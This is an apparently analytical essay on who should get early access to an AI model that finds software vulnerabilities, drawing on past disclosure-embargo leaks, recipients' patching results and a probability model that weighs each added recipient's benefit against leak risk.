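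Microsoft's early-access program leaked in March 2012. The researcher Luigi Auriemma had found a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. He reported it through the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to the software's makers. Microsoft published the patch on 13 March. Within three days, code that crashed unpatched machines appeared on a Chinese website. Auriemma recognised the exact data he had written to demonstrate the flaw, and the code also contained what looked like Microsoft's internal case reference. Someone had evidently copied the confidential material, since an attacker working backwards from the patch would not have produced either detail.

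Microsoft acknowledged that the code appeared to match what it had sent to MAPP members. On 3 May it expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese security company, from the program, saying the company had broken its confidentiality agreement. Microsoft gave few details of how the code had got from the company to the website, but said it had tightened its controls. The code could crash a computer but not take it over. Security companies feared that someone would extend it into a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, but no large outbreak followed.

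This is the best-documented leak by a recipient, and it happened roughly three and a half years after the program began. Auriemma's data made it traceable. If DPTech had passed on a written description instead, an attacker could have used it to write different code, and Microsoft might have assumed that code was developed by studying the published patch.

Leaks were suspected in two later cases but have not been confirmed. In March 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a MAPP member had leaked details of flaws in Exchange, its email server. Microsoft had sent members demonstration code on 23 February, and a second wave of attacks, which investigators believed had begun on 28 February, used tools that resembled it. But other attackers had been exploiting the same flaws since January without help from MAPP, and those behind the second wave could have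 learned from them.

The 2025 case concerns SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents within an organisation. A Vietnamese researcher demonstrated an attack on it at a hacking contest in Berlin in May. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest and belongs to MAPP, has said that Microsoft notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft traced the earliest attempts to exploit the flaws to 7 July, the day before it released the patches. Attackers then found a way around the patches, and from 18 July they broke into SharePoint servers on a large scale. The Dutch company Eye Security counted more than 400 victims, and the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons was among those affected. Microsoft attributed attacks to three groups based in China, two of which it linked to the state.

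The timing is the main evidence of a leak, because an attacker who had only the patches could not have started on 7 July. But the contest had shown in May that such an attack was possible, and another team could have found the flaws independently. Even if a member did leak them, that would explain the early attempts better than it would explain the mass break-ins, which came ten days after the patches, when anyone could study them and see that they were incomplete.

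Microsoft changed its rules without publicly establishing who, if anyone, was responsible. A spokesman said in August 2025 that the company had stopped sending demonstration code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, and would instead give them a general written description when the patch came out. The restriction covers China, where since 2021 companies have had to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours. A member under such rules could face pressure to hand over confidential information even if no employee acted dishonestly, and a confidentiality agreement with Microsoft would be little protection. The restriction also means that those members' security products start to recognise an attack later, and their customers may be exposed in the meantime.

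### Embargoes that broke early

An embargo is an agreement among everyone who knows of a flaw to stay silent until a set date. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University arranges many of them. It receives reports of flaws, warns the companies whose products are affected, and publishes an advisory after they have had time to respond.

In March 2003 someone using the name hack4life posted several of CERT/CC's confidential drafts to Full-Disclosure, a public mailing list for security flaws. One draft concerned Kerberos, a system that many universities and companies use for logins. Another described a flaw in a software library from Sun Microsystems that other companies had built into their own products. CERT/CC published its official advisory on the Sun library within days. In June someone using the same name leaked another draft, about programs that open PDF files.

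Suspicion fell on employees of the companies that had received the drafts, or an intruder in one company's systems, but nobody has publicly identified the leaker. The second round of leaks suggests that the source had still not been cut off three months after the first. CERT/CC sent each draft to every company whose product might have the flaw, which can mean dozens of companies when the flaw is in a widely copied library. It could not easily shorten that list, because any company it left out would not have shipped a fix.

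The embargo on Meltdown and Spectre lasted much longer and ended without a deliberate leak. These were flaws in processors from Intel and other makers that let one program read another's data. Jann Horn, a researcher at Google, reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and the companies eventually agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and some of the developers of Linux, the open-source operating system that runs most cloud servers, also learned of the flaws during the embargo.

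Linux developers write and discuss their code in public, so they could not hide the repair. Late in 2017 observers noticed them rushing through a large change that would slow computers down, with little explanation. On 26 December an AMD engineer asked them to exempt his company's chips, and his public message strongly hinted at the flaw in other chips by explaining what AMD's did not do. The technology site The Register outlined the problem on 2 January, and outside researchers were close to reproducing the attack. Google and the others published on 3 January, six days early.

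No known attacks resulted from the lost six days, but organizations left out of the early notice suffered. The developers of FreeBSD, another open-source operating system, learned of the flaws only in late December, and smaller cloud companies found out from the news. Intel later acknowledged to Congress that the US government's cyber response team also found out from the news. In 2019 the Linux developers adopted a written procedure for secret hardware flaws, with encrypted mailing lists and named contacts at each company.

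Releasing a fix early can also expose a flaw. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef told software makers in confidence about KRACK, a flaw he had found in the way Wi-Fi networks encrypt traffic. OpenBSD's developers released their fix at the end of August with his reluctant consent, about seven weeks before he published. Anyone who studied their change could have worked out the flaw while most other systems were still vulnerable. Vanhoef then decided to notify OpenBSD closer to the end of future embargoes. He did not accuse its developers of leaking anything, since they had used his warning as intended, to protect their users.

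Glasswing's recipients face the same difficulty whenever they repair open-source code. Every published fix reveals one of the model's findings, and a burst of similar fixes across unrelated projects could show attackers which kinds of flaw the model finds well. Adding maintainers to the program increases the number of these fixes. They are leaks only in a weak sense, since the alternative is to leave the flaws in place.

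### How much the record can show

Most of these leaks became known because someone made them public. A person with knowledge of the forum group spoke to a journalist, hack4life posted to a mailing list, and someone put the Remote Desktop code on a website. A spy or criminal who obtained the same material would have good reason to keep it secret.

Some thefts have been discovered only long after they began. In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed that an intruder had been reading confidential entries in its bug tracker since at least September 2014, and possibly for a year before that. The intruder got in with the password of a privileged user, who had reused it on another website that was breached. Of the 185 confidential entries the intruder opened, 53 described severe security flaws. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of those, but one of the other ten remained unfixed for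 almost a year after the intruder saw it. Mozilla believed that attackers had used at least one of the stolen flaws against Firefox users.

Vendor-sec, a private mailing list on which Linux distributors shared unpublished flaws, ended in a similar way. In March 2011 its moderator found that an intruder had probably been reading the list's email since at least January. After he announced the break-in, the intruder returned and wrecked the server, and the list closed. In 2013, intruders stole the contents of Microsoft's database of unfixed flaws. The theft became public only in 2017, when Reuters reported former employees' accounts of it. Both thefts were from a central store of flaws, not from an individual member's copy.

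The record is also distorted in the other direction, because embargoes that hold are rarely news. Many have presumably held without outsiders hearing of them. One became famous because the flaw was so serious. In March 2008 Dan Kaminsky met 16 experts at Microsoft's headquarters to discuss a flaw in the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use. The makers of the affected software prepared patches in secret and released them together on 8 July. The details came out two weeks later, after another researcher guessed them and a security company accidentally published a confirmation. Kaminsky had hoped to keep the details secret for a month after the release, but they had stayed secret until the patches were available.

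The leak rate is easiest to estimate for MAPP, because its membership has been fairly stable for many years. If it averaged 80 members over the 17 years to 2025, it had one confirmed leak in about 16,000 member-months, or three if both suspicions are correct. At those rates, a program with 200 recipients would have one leak every two to seven years.

That estimate is probably too optimistic for a program like Glasswing. The count leaves out leaks that nobody noticed, and MAPP members hold each secret only briefly, while a Glasswing recipient can use the model all month. If the risk grows with how long a secret is held, and MAPP members held one for about two days a month, the rate for continuous access would be 15 times higher. The same 200 recipients would then leak about once every two to five months. The window would close less often than that, because some leaks would be as harmless as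 the forum group's appears to have been. Glasswing's large software companies may also guard their accounts better than the average MAPP member.

Glasswing's history does not yet show how often its recipients leak. No leak by one of them appears to have become public by early November 2026. The programme had about 50 recipient organisations from April and 200 from June, which makes roughly 1,100 recipient-months without a known leak. If each recipient had a leak rate of *r* per month, and all leaks came to light, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *r*)<sup>1,100</sup>, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.27%. The lack of known leaks is therefore reasonable evidence against any higher rate, but at 0.27% a month, 200 recipients would still leak about once every two months. If some leaks have gone unnoticed, the true rate could be higher. A count of suspicious logins in Anthropic's access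 logs, including those that never became news, could narrow the range, but the company does not appear to have published one.

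## How much does each kind of recipient add to defence?

Attackers can still exploit a flaw that a recipient has found but nobody has fixed, so counts of flaws found overstate how much early access adds to defence. The gain depends on whether the recipient can repair code, change settings or block attacks, and on how many people those measures protect.

### What the recipients found

Anthropic reported on 22 May 2026 that roughly 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about a month. Most had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found about 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the model had a lower false-alarm rate than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities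 in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was withholding the details behind such figures and asking people to trust it. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Later evidence suggests that its advantage is real but limited. According to Help Net Security, an unnamed security firm told Anthropic in November that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found were missed by all the other frontier models the firm tested. At least one other model found each of the rest. If that result is typical, a recipient that already uses several other strong models gains much less from Mythos than the totals suggest.

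Public records confirm that software makers are fixing far more flaws than before. Epoch AI (2026) counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) published by 21 major companies and projects. There were about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, roughly five times the monthly record from before the announcement of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI is almost certain that easier discovery explains some of the rise, but allows for other causes. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed around 100 vulnerabilities a month in 2025 and nearly 1,100 in November 2026. These counts combine flaws found with Mythos, with other AI tools and by hand, so they cannot show how much Glasswing contributed.

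### From finding a flaw to removing it

Outsiders can see only some of the steps between a suspected flaw and an installed patch. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco often fix their own software without saying how they found the flaw. More is known about Anthropic's own search of open-source projects, because Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so they can be compared with the latest ones.

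| Stage | Open-source projects, 22 May | Open-source projects, 2 November | Partners' own findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 23,019 candidates | 37,966 candidates | Over 10,000 high or critical by 22 May |
| Confirmed | 1,587 of 1,752 reviewed (high or critical only) | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed | At least 129,000 from April to July, at second hand |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 in 281 projects | 5,087 in 680 projects | No total |
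| Patched | 97 | 629 | No total; 271 in Firefox 150 |
| Deployed | No known count | No known count | No known count |

The figure of 129,000 should be treated with caution. Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic* (2026) takes it from Centrii, a security company for renewable-energy sites, which attributes it to Anthropic. The figure comes without a breakdown by severity or a count of how many flaws the partners fixed.

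In the open-source totals, a candidate is any crash or suspected vulnerability that the model reports, before anyone checks it. Outside security firms had reviewed only about 17% of the candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those. Cornelißen adds that Anthropic counts duplicates as valid, along with flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers and warns that these may contain false positives.

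The number of patches is disputed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. VulnCheck has an interest in the subject because it sells vulnerability data, but its number is genuine, and Cornelißen traces it to the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. The higher total of 629 includes every finding for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. This total is the better measure of patching, but it covers only one in eight of the flaws reported.

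In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. The age of the reports no longer explains much, because the 90 days had passed by late August for all 1,596 reports sent by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for these reports, about 60% of the reports still had no known patch in November. Some of those were probably false alarms or silent fixes, but overload is now the most likely explanation for much of the backlog.

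Nobody appears to have counted how many computers have received the fixes. A flaw in OpenJDK, the software that runs many Java programs, shows why installation takes so long. The developers released a fix on 17 November, but operators have to replace OpenJDK everywhere they use it, including inside every container image (a package containing a program and everything it needs to run). Hackaday warns that the scanners many companies use to find vulnerable components will miss the flaw. Attackers are also getting faster. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) cites Google's finding that at least one criminal or spying operation can turn a new patch into a working attack with no human involved.

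### Why the gains differ

| Recipient | What it can change | Who benefits | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software maintainer | Its own code | Everyone who installs the fix | Engineers' time; users who update late |
| Operator | Its own code, settings and control systems | The operator and the people it serves | Suppliers' patches; the cost of shutting down |
| Security vendor | Its products and its customers' defences | Its customers | Cost; attacks its products fail to recognise |
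| Government | Its own systems, public warnings, orders to agencies | Agencies and anyone who acts on the warnings | Staff; little power over private companies |

A maintainer's fix can reach the most people. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections, and built an exploit for it. An attacker could have used the flaw to set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. But Anthropic found this flaw in its own search, so wolfSSL's developers did not need access to the model to benefit.

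Giving a maintainer access does more to speed up repair. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them over a longer period. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who receive reports from outside. The two sets of flaws may differ in severity and difficulty, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a maintainer with paid engineers will fix much more when it runs the search itself.

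Companies that run their own software as an online service, such as Cloudflare, can deliver fixes fastest because they repair their own servers and their customers have nothing to install. Fixes from makers of industrial equipment take much longer to have an effect, because customers have to apply them to their equipment. Rockwell Automation, whose products control factory machinery, announced in September that it was using Mythos 5 to look for vulnerabilities, but gave no results.

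Recipients also gain less when they search the same code again. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each round with a new Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. Mythos 5.2 still made roughly twice as many discoveries as Mythos 5.1, so a stronger model can partly reverse the decline. A maintainer whose code no such model has examined should gain more from access than Mozilla would from another month with the same model.

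Operators fix fewer flaws that affect other people, but they know things about their own systems that no supplier can see. A power company knows which machines it has connected to the internet, which passwords its contractors share, and which old devices it could disconnect. Before a patch is available or can be installed, the operator may still be able to block an attack. For instance, an operator that could not update OpenJDK could start Java with an option that switched off the faulty code. A model that can analyse both the flaw and the operator's network could help find such measures and check that they work.

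The evidence for this kind of gain is thin so far. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that they worked far faster than a human expert could have, though a failed test on a simulation can't cut off customers' water, as one on a real plant could. After a criminal took over a customer's email account, one bank in Glasswing used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, which no patch would have prevented.

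Infobae, citing Bloomberg, reports that Duke Energy and other American utilities got access to Anthropic's models only in late summer, after asking for months. They are still testing the models and building them into their defences. They will probably make far fewer fixes than Microsoft, but a successful attack on one of them could cut off power to everyone it supplies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the organisations Anthropic added in June, a major attack on just one could affect more than 100 million people. Many of those organisations maintain code that other companies rely on, so the estimate doesn't describe a typical utility.

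Security vendors can protect customers before a patch exists, as the members of Microsoft's program do. Dragos, which makes products that guard energy and water networks, joined Glasswing and uses Mythos Preview on those products. A single vendor can reach hundreds of utilities that would never get access themselves. However, the unpatched flaw stays in the utilities' systems, and a slightly different attack may get through. Vendors also need to fix flaws in their own products. After Palo Alto Networks gained access to Mythos Preview, one of its releases contained over five times as many patches as usual.

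Nobody has published comparable measurements for governments. Their main advantage is being able to tell many organisations what to fix first and order their own agencies to do it. The American cyber agency CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. In November it added a flaw in OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote logins, and gave federal agencies three days to patch it. Only around 200 of this year's roughly 95,000 CVEs are on the list, so it is short enough for a busy operator to start with. But CISA adds a flaw only after someone has exploited it. With early access to findings, a government could warn operators sooner, provided it had people to work out which findings mattered.

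Governments are short of such people too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds severity scores and other details to CVEs, and processed more than 42,000 of them in 2025. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) explains that NIST can no longer keep up, and now prioritizes flaws that attackers have used or that affect federal or critical software. Other government work takes longer than the exclusive window. The US Department of Energy's Project Armor, which inspects and strengthens important energy sites, is a five-year program, according to MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026).

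### Is patching now the bottleneck?

Anthropic believes that models can find flaws faster than people can check, report and fix them, and some open-source maintainers have asked the company to slow down. Maintainers need about two weeks, on average, to fix one of the more serious flaws its model finds. If maintainers are already behind, more recipients looking for flaws will lengthen the backlog and the lists of unpatched flaws that a thief could steal.

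In May, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a program that transfers data between computers and is built into many products, spent hours checking five flaws that Mythos had supposedly confirmed. He found only one vulnerability, of low severity. He later received 45 more reports from Anthropic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that, of the first 34 he had worked through or published, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity; VulnCheck lists the other nine as awaiting assessment. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, which saves its developers work but lets attackers read those reports before a fix is ready.

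Additional searchers also keep finding the same flaws. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and 1,670 in November. The OpenSSH developers have noticed that different researchers often independently find a bug that an AI tool has already found. The developers now release fixes more frequently instead of saving them up. Attackers with similar tools could presumably find those bugs too. A second recipient that searches the same code therefore adds little, but one that gets known flaws fixed sooner adds more than it did before.

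The bottleneck is a good reason not to add recipients who would search popular open-source projects and send the results to the same few volunteers. It is a much weaker reason to exclude a company that has never searched its own software this way and employs people who can fix it. Those repairs wouldn't take Stenberg's time away from curl. The objection hardly applies to an operator that uses the model to correct its own settings, since no maintainer has to do anything.

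Recipients could also help clear the backlog. Many Glasswing partners already use the model to write patches and to check new code before they release it. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for organisations that patch open-source projects, automate some of the work, or try to make projects resistant to whole classes of attack. The fund pays in Claude credits, which organisations can use to generate patches, but maintainers are mainly short of people who know the project and can decide whether a patch is safe to accept.

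Faster patching by maintainers also makes more work for operators, who have to test and install everything the maintainers release. Microsoft's October release fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities at once, and Hackaday calls administrators' position unenviable. Oracle has moved from quarterly security updates to monthly ones. Operators have good reason to test first. In April, a Microsoft security update failed to install on many Windows servers, and could send the servers that manage a company's logins into a loop of restarts. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished checking them. Those customers get fixes sooner but have to do the testing themselves.

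If operators cannot keep up with new fixes, each added maintainer will bring less protection than you would expect from the number of fixes they produce. There is then a stronger case for giving early access to recipients that help with installation, such as security vendors, and to operators that can find temporary protection while they wait.

VulnCheck also questions whether all this work is urgent. It attributes 442 of this year's CVEs to Anthropic and knows of attackers exploiting only two. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed them before attackers learned of them, which is the purpose of early access. The count doesn't show which explanation is right, but it gives operators reason to rank the fixes by how dangerous the flaws are.

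### Small utilities and rural telecom providers

Small operators are exposed to the same attacks as large ones but often have nobody who could use a model like Mythos. To benefit from a scan, an organisation has to run the model, check its findings, decide which matter and install patches across its network. Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) covers a panel at which Vaibhav Garg of the internet provider Comcast said many organisations cannot do these things. The problem is worst among small and rural telecom providers. Jay Harmon, who runs the consultancy BorderHawk, warned that attackers' AI can find such a company's weaknesses from outside its network.

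An account alone would do little for a rural provider with two technicians. It might leave the company worse off, with a list of its own weaknesses that it has no time to fix and may not store safely. Anthropic's program for American state, local, tribal and territorial governments partly addresses this. SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments* reports that smaller bodies can apply for up to $100,000 in credits, and that those responsible for power, water or transit can apply for more. Participants use public Claude models and get hands-on support and weekly training. The credits should buy plenty of scanning, since Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000. Training may help existing staff use the results, but it does not add staff to install the fixes.

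Small operators depend on their suppliers for patches and may not be allowed to examine the code they run. For them, the most valuable recipient is often the company that makes their billing system or pump controller, as long as they can install its updates. The next most useful is probably a security company that monitors their network.

### Giving the model or giving its results

Recipients can benefit from a model without being able to send it their own requests. Since August, Claude Security customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). They receive a description of each flaw, a severity rating and a suggested fix, which a person must approve, but they cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit. Anthropic is also helping security companies build the model into their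 products, so that a hospital's staff, for example, would see an alert or a proposed patch without using the model directly. This indirect access reaches more people than direct access and is harder to misuse.

The form of the result matters a great deal to people with little time. Findings are the easiest to supply but leave the most work to the recipient. OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched in October, examines open-source projects for free and sends reports that no human has reviewed. Its severity ratings may also be misleading. In one analysis cited by VulnCheck, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

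Checking findings before reporting them seems to help get them fixed. Cornelißen runs KIberschutz, a much smaller AI scanning project that verifies every flaw before reporting it and includes a demonstration. He says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. This is his account of his own project, which covers only 15 programs, and the difference from Anthropic's rate of one in eight may partly reflect easier flaws or less busy maintainers. His approach is also limited, as Anthropic's was, by how many findings people can check in a day.

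A patch saves a maintainer more time than a vulnerability report does, though someone must still review the patch. An operator needs a patch that its supplier has tested, or a service that will install it. A small utility would probably benefit most from a security company that runs the model, checks the results and makes the changes on its behalf.

Some recipients need the model itself. A maintainer may want to ask follow-up questions about unusual code, or build an exploit to confirm a finding. A large operator may need to test whether an intruder could get from its office computers to its control room. A scanning product built for one task cannot do these things. Direct access is therefore most valuable to recipients with skilled staff and systems that a standard scan would not cover. Most other organisations could get much of the benefit from scan results.

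### The October 2026 plan for critical infrastructure

On 8 October, Anthropic announced a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program that follows much of this reasoning. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company will supply models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that already protect infrastructure. Those companies will use this help to find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. The eleven founding partners, none of which is a utility, include the security companies CrowdStrike, Dragos and Nozomi Networks, the consultancies Accenture and Deloitte, and the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation.

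Engineers and outside specialists help with the shortage of staff, which access alone does not. They may also handle old control systems more easily than a distant software company could. Hitachi (2026) explains that infrastructure operators often cannot shut systems down for long enough to install a patch. A water company might have to wait months for planned maintenance, and would need some other protection until then. Specialists who know the equipment could separate it from the rest of the network or watch it for signs of attack.

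Anthropic has not explained how its partners will test and install fixes without interrupting service, whether they will get the models free, or who will pay for the computing. The answers matter most to small utilities. Large power companies can already hire firms like Deloitte, but a rural water supplier may not be able to afford one even if the model is free.

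## How can the gain from one more recipient be weighed against the leak risk?

An added recipient brings fixes and other protection, but also a chance that a leak ends the exclusive window early for everyone. One can compare the two by estimating how many months the window is likely to last and how much the recipients achieve each month. The evidence on leak rates is too thin for a firm answer, but a simple model shows which facts would change the result.

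The simplest calculation ignores time. Suppose each of *n* recipients independently has the same chance *p* of leaking at some point during the program. The chance that none leaks is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 1%, the chance of a leak is 39% with 50 recipients and 87% with 200, which were roughly Glasswing's sizes in April and June 2026.

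A developer can't decide from these percentages alone whether to admit the extra 150 recipients. The percentages don't distinguish a leak in the first week from one in the last, when the window is about to close anyway, and they don't account for what the recipients do with the model.

### How secrets fail as more people share them

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimates how the chance that a large hoax, such as a faked Moon landing, comes to light grows over time. In its model, *N* people share a secret, each has a chance *p* of exposing it in any year, and a single exposure ends it. The chance of exposure in a given year is φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, and the chance of exposure within *t* years is 1 − *e*<sup>−φ*t*</sup>.

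Grimes estimated *p* from three exposed secrets: the US National Security Agency's surveillance of internet users, American health officials' withholding of treatment from men with syphilis in the Tuskegee study, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. For each, he took the largest plausible number of people who knew and the years until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by then. This gave about 4 in a million per person per year for the first two cases and 245 in a million for the FBI. At the lower rate, about 2,500 people would have a 95% chance of keeping a secret for five years, but only half as many would have that chance over ten.

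Grimes's rates apply to people, so an organisation's leak rate should depend on how many of its staff have access. A recipient that gave 100 employees access would have between a 0.003% and 0.2% chance of leaking each month. That range is too wide to be much help, and there are reasons to doubt that it applies to an early-access program at all. Grimes counted only deliberate or accidental exposure by insiders, but an outsider may also steal a recipient's key. His three secrets were also abuses that a conscientious employee had reason to reveal. He acknowledges that his estimates of *p* may be too high because he used only secrets that came out, although his generous counts of the people involved lower the estimates. A critique in the magazine Little Atoms calls the model "a standard probability curve with some improbable assumptions plugged into it".

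Grimes also had to correct his formula, because in the original the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as the people who knew it died, which is impossible. His *Correction* (2016) adds up the risk over time instead, which also suits a program whose membership grows. A smaller remaining problem is that φ is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the model's expected number of leaks can't exceed one a year, however large the group. Adding the individual leak rates avoids this.

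### The expected length of the window

Let Λ be the total leak rate per month, the developer's own rate plus those of all the recipients. The rates add up in this way if the sources are independent. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, combines an attacker's routes to a model by the same method. If any leak closes the window, the chance that it is still open after *t* months is *e*<sup>−Λ*t*</sup>. Adding up that chance from the start until the natural close, *T* months later, gives the expected window:

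*E* = (1 − *e*<sup>−Λ*T*</sup>) / Λ

*E* is close to *T* when leaks are very unlikely, and close to 1/Λ, the average wait for a leak, when they are likely.

Suppose the developer has a leak rate of 0.02 a month, each recipient has a rate of 0.001, and the window would close after nine months without a leak. With 50 recipients, the total leak rate Λ is 0.07 a month and the expected window is 6.7 months. With 200, Λ is 0.22 and the expected window is 3.9 months. The developer's rate is a guess, but the recipients' rate is close to the one implied by the single confirmed leak from Microsoft's program, adjusted for recipients who can use a model all month.

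The shorter window is worth accepting only if the newcomers contribute enough. If every recipient achieves the same amount each month, 50 recipients get a total of 334 recipient-months of exclusive use, and 200 get 784. The original 50 lose 2.8 months each, or 138 recipient-months in total, but the 150 newcomers gain 588. Under this assumption, each additional recipient raises the total by less than the one before, and the total can never pass 1,000.

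Now suppose that some recipients are far more useful than others and that the developer admits the most useful first. The *k*-th recipient achieves 1/*k* as much per month as the first, so the second achieves half as much and the tenth a tenth. Fifty recipients then achieve the equivalent of 30.0 months of the first recipient's work. Two hundred achieve only 23.0, because the 150 extra recipients shorten the window for everyone but together do less in a month than the first two. The total is highest with about 54 recipients.

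Glasswing's early results do not settle which case is more realistic. The number of flaws found looks fairly even across partners, with most finding hundreds each, but the benefits are probably much less even because some recipients' fixes protect far more people than others'.

The unequal case also assumes that the developer can tell in advance who will be most useful. Picking 50 of the same 200 candidates at random would achieve only 9.8 on average, less than half of what admitting all 200 would. The value of a short list therefore depends on how well the developer can judge who belongs on it.

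### How the natural close changes the best number

A leak can take away only the time that remains before attackers would have caught up anyway. The sooner the natural close, the less a leak costs and the more recipients it makes sense to admit. With the same illustrative leak rates, the results are:

| Months to natural close | Expected window with 50 recipients | Expected window with 200 recipients | Best number if the *k*-th contributes 1/*k* |
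|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 months | 2.2 months | About 130 |
| 6 | 4.9 months | 3.3 months | About 75 |
| 9 | 6.7 months | 3.9 months | About 54 |
| 18 | 10.2 months | 4.5 months | About 32 |
| No natural close | 14.3 months | 4.5 months | About 10 |

If early access ends naturally after three months, 200 recipients do slightly better than 50 even in the unequal case (12.9 versus 12.2). For a candidate who might join partway through, *T* is the time left, so a candidate the developer was right to refuse at the start may be worth admitting later.

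The natural close is also uncertain, so Commey treats the time until attackers get a substitute as random, with a constant chance of it happening at any moment. If the natural close still comes after nine months on average under this assumption, the expected window is 1/(Λ + 1/9). The best number of recipients in the unequal case then falls from 54 to about 40, partly because the window would sometimes last much longer than nine months without a leak, so a leak can cut more time from it.

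### A rule for adding the next recipient

A developer rarely has to choose between 50 recipients and 200. More often it has a list and must decide about one more candidate. Let *B* be what the existing recipients achieve together each month, *b<sub>k</sub>* what the candidate would add, and λ<sub>*k*</sub> the candidate's leak rate. Without the candidate, the program is worth *B* × *E*(Λ), where *E*(Λ) is the expected window at total leak rate Λ. With the candidate, it is worth (*B* + *b<sub>k</sub>*) × *E*(Λ + λ<sub>*k*</sub>). The second amount is larger if

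*b<sub>k</sub>* / *B* > *E*(Λ) / *E*(Λ + λ<sub>*k*</sub>) − 1

The left side is the candidate's benefit as a share of what the program already achieves, and the right side measures how much the candidate would shorten the window. If the program has 50 recipients and the window would naturally close after nine months, a candidate with the standard leak rate must add at least 0.4% to the program's monthly output. The average recipient contributes 2%, so the candidate needs to be only a fifth as useful as the average. With 200 recipients, the candidate must be about three-fifths as useful as the average.

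A careless candidate would have to contribute more to justify its inclusion. If its leak rate were 0.01 a month, ten times the standard rate, it would have to add 4.1% to the output of the first 50, about twice what an average member contributes. A large maintainer might add that much, but a small operator probably would not.

Two approximations make the rule easier to use. If the natural close is far away, the right side is about λ<sub>*k*</sub>/Λ, so the candidate's share of the benefit must exceed its share of the leak risk. If the natural close is near, the right side is about λ<sub>*k*</sub>*T*/2, because a leak would on average come halfway through the window and cut off the remaining half.

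The best number of recipients also depends on the developer's own security. If the developer is likely to leak anyway, each recipient adds less to the danger. In the unequal case, raising the developer's leak rate from 0.02 to 0.1 a month increases the best number from 54 to about 61. Poor security is still harmful, since the higher rate would shorten the expected window for 50 recipients from 6.7 to 4.9 months.

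The benefit in the rule should be what the candidate gains over the models it can already use. Commey similarly notes that defenders outside the program may find substitutes, so an analysis that ignores those substitutes can overstate how much restricting access harms these defenders.

### The cost of attackers' access

So far the calculation has assumed that an early close only takes away the rest of the recipients' head start. An early close may also do harm, because attackers can use the model against people whom no recipient has protected. Let *c* be the harm from each month that attackers have the model before the natural close, in the same units as the benefit. The program is then worth *B* × *E* − *c* × (*T* − *E*). The left side of the rule now has *B* + *c* in place of *B*, so a higher *c* makes every candidate harder to justify.

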